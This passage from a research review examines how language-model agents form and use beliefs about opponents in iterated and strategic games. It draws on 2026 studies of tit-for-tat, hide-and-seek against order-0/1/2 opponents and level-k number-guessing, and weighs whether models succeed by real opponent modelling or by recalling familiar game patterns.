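*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting against opponents with simple strategies. One opponent played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The model ended up wrong about this opponent in almost half the rounds. Over time, it learned to cooperate in games where it identified tit-for-tat, and its results suffered in games where it didn't.

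The error might last because tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move. If the model believes its opponent always defects, it will defect too, and then keep seeing the defections it expected. It would have to cooperate to discover its mistake, much as the robot that believed it was disliked would have had to look at the other robot's face.

Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model also started with some wrong beliefs and cooperated when defecting would have earned more. It had identified the opponent by rounds 11 to 20. An occasional defection may have been enough to identify it, since this opponent never retaliates.

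*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared what models wrote about a game with what researchers could read from the models' internal activity. The internal activity contained better information about the opponent's strategy than the written reports did, so an agent that plans from its own written hypotheses, as in Hypothetical Minds, may miss some of that information. The information became less stable over long games. Even when it was present, the models did not reliably choose the best action, so wrong beliefs explain only part of their poor play.

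*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a hide-and-seek game to test more precisely how much beliefs matter. Models chose between two options for 50 rounds, trying to match the opponent's choice as the seeker or avoid it as the hider. The opponents were programs of order 0, 1 or 2, so the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted and how likely it was to choose each option.

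In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best option 36 times using its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 52 times when given the true belief. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs shuffled between decisions, so the content of the beliefs mattered. When GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's belief from the history, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%.

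More reasoning did not reliably help. Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief before predicting its move made no clear difference to prediction accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B hid successfully from the order-2 opponent in 48.4% of rounds with low reasoning effort, 47.0% with medium and 47.7% with high. A format that asked for the opponent's strategy and next move before the final choice raised GPT-5.4's score as a hider against the order-2 opponent by about 9 points per match. The same kind of format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 to 32 points against a simple opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss.

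None of these experiments gave an agent a false hypothesis at the start, followed the agent over many steps and varied how much it reasoned. There seems to be no published test of this kind for language-model agents, so it is still unclear whether more reasoning tends to correct a wrong first hypothesis or entrench it.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect correction in some cases. It treats language models as approximately Bayesian learners that update their predictions as the game goes on. Its argument requires that the model never assign zero probability to something that can happen, the same condition that limited the agents in the tiger problem. In practice, an agent that writes hypotheses also cannot plan from one that the model never writes down.

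### Could success come from familiar patterns?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known games, so they might play well by recalling the usual answer, without predicting what their particular opponent will do.

Some of the evidence for this objection comes from number-guessing games. In a common version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 guesses 33.3, a player who expects others to do this guesses 22.2, and the next step is 14.8. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models generally reasoned more steps ahead, up to 14 billion parameters, but finds no sign that models adjusted the number of steps during play. The paper argues that models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with that type of game.

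In the same paper's public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. People reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while the steepest decline in any setting with language models was 0.63. The few declines in those settings all came from one small model.

Another experiment seems at first to show more adaptation. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi describe it in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model played a game in which they chose numbers from 0 to 200 and tried to guess half the average. Before each round, every model predicted the average.

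| Round | True average | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The researchers conclude that the larger models followed the average more accurately, but in these figures the 3-billion-parameter model came closest. Its average error from round 2 onward was 16.4, compared with 22.6 for the largest model. Simply repeating the previous round's average would have given an error of 21.7, and the smallest model's last two predictions do exactly this. A model can therefore produce a falling series of predictions by following the numbers it has already been given, without forecasting how the others will change their guesses. The table covers only five rounds, which is too few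 to rank the models.

Stronger models may also win by finding more complex patterns instead of reasoning through more levels of beliefs about beliefs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) searched for short programs that reproduced how people and models played a repeated game. All the programs predicted the opponent's next move from its past moves, and none took into account what the opponent expected of the player. The paper calls this level 1, which is order 0 in this report's terms. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, apparently because they tracked more detailed patterns in the opponent's moves.

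Choosing a different game does not always reveal a player's level of reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a negotiation over dividing items in which a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player, so, as with the vending machines, an observer cannot tell the two apart from their choices.

The hide-and-seek experiments give the clearest support for the objection. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, which raised its average score as a seeker against the order-2 opponent from −13.5 to 2.3. Training that also included descriptions of the opponent's strategy improved play too. But in a small test, a model trained this way made less accurate forecasts than it would have by always giving each option a 50% chance. In a game with two options, a player only needs to know which one is more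 likely, so play can improve a lot while forecasts stay poor.

One reply is that models also succeed in situations with no standard answer to recall. Slater and colleagues required plans made of actions, and GPT-5 did better than people. But GPT-5 did worse when the context changed, as a model that relies on familiar situations would, so the objection may still be partly right.

Hypothetical Minds compared versions of its agent with and without hypothesis testing. Both used the same language model, with the same knowledge of rock-paper-scissors. The version that checked its hypotheses against the opponent's moves did better, so at least part of its success came from evidence gathered during the game. The hypotheses may still have been familiar to the model, because strategies such as always playing rock are easy to recall. This need not be a weakness in a planner, provided that it drops a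 hypothesis when the opponent's moves contradict it.

Xie and colleagues propose a more decisive test. The opponents would show the same simple cues, such as how often they choose each option, but a player who tracked their beliefs would move differently from one who reacted only to those cues. The model would also have to predict the opponent accurately during live play, and less accurately when the researchers gave it the wrong beliefs.
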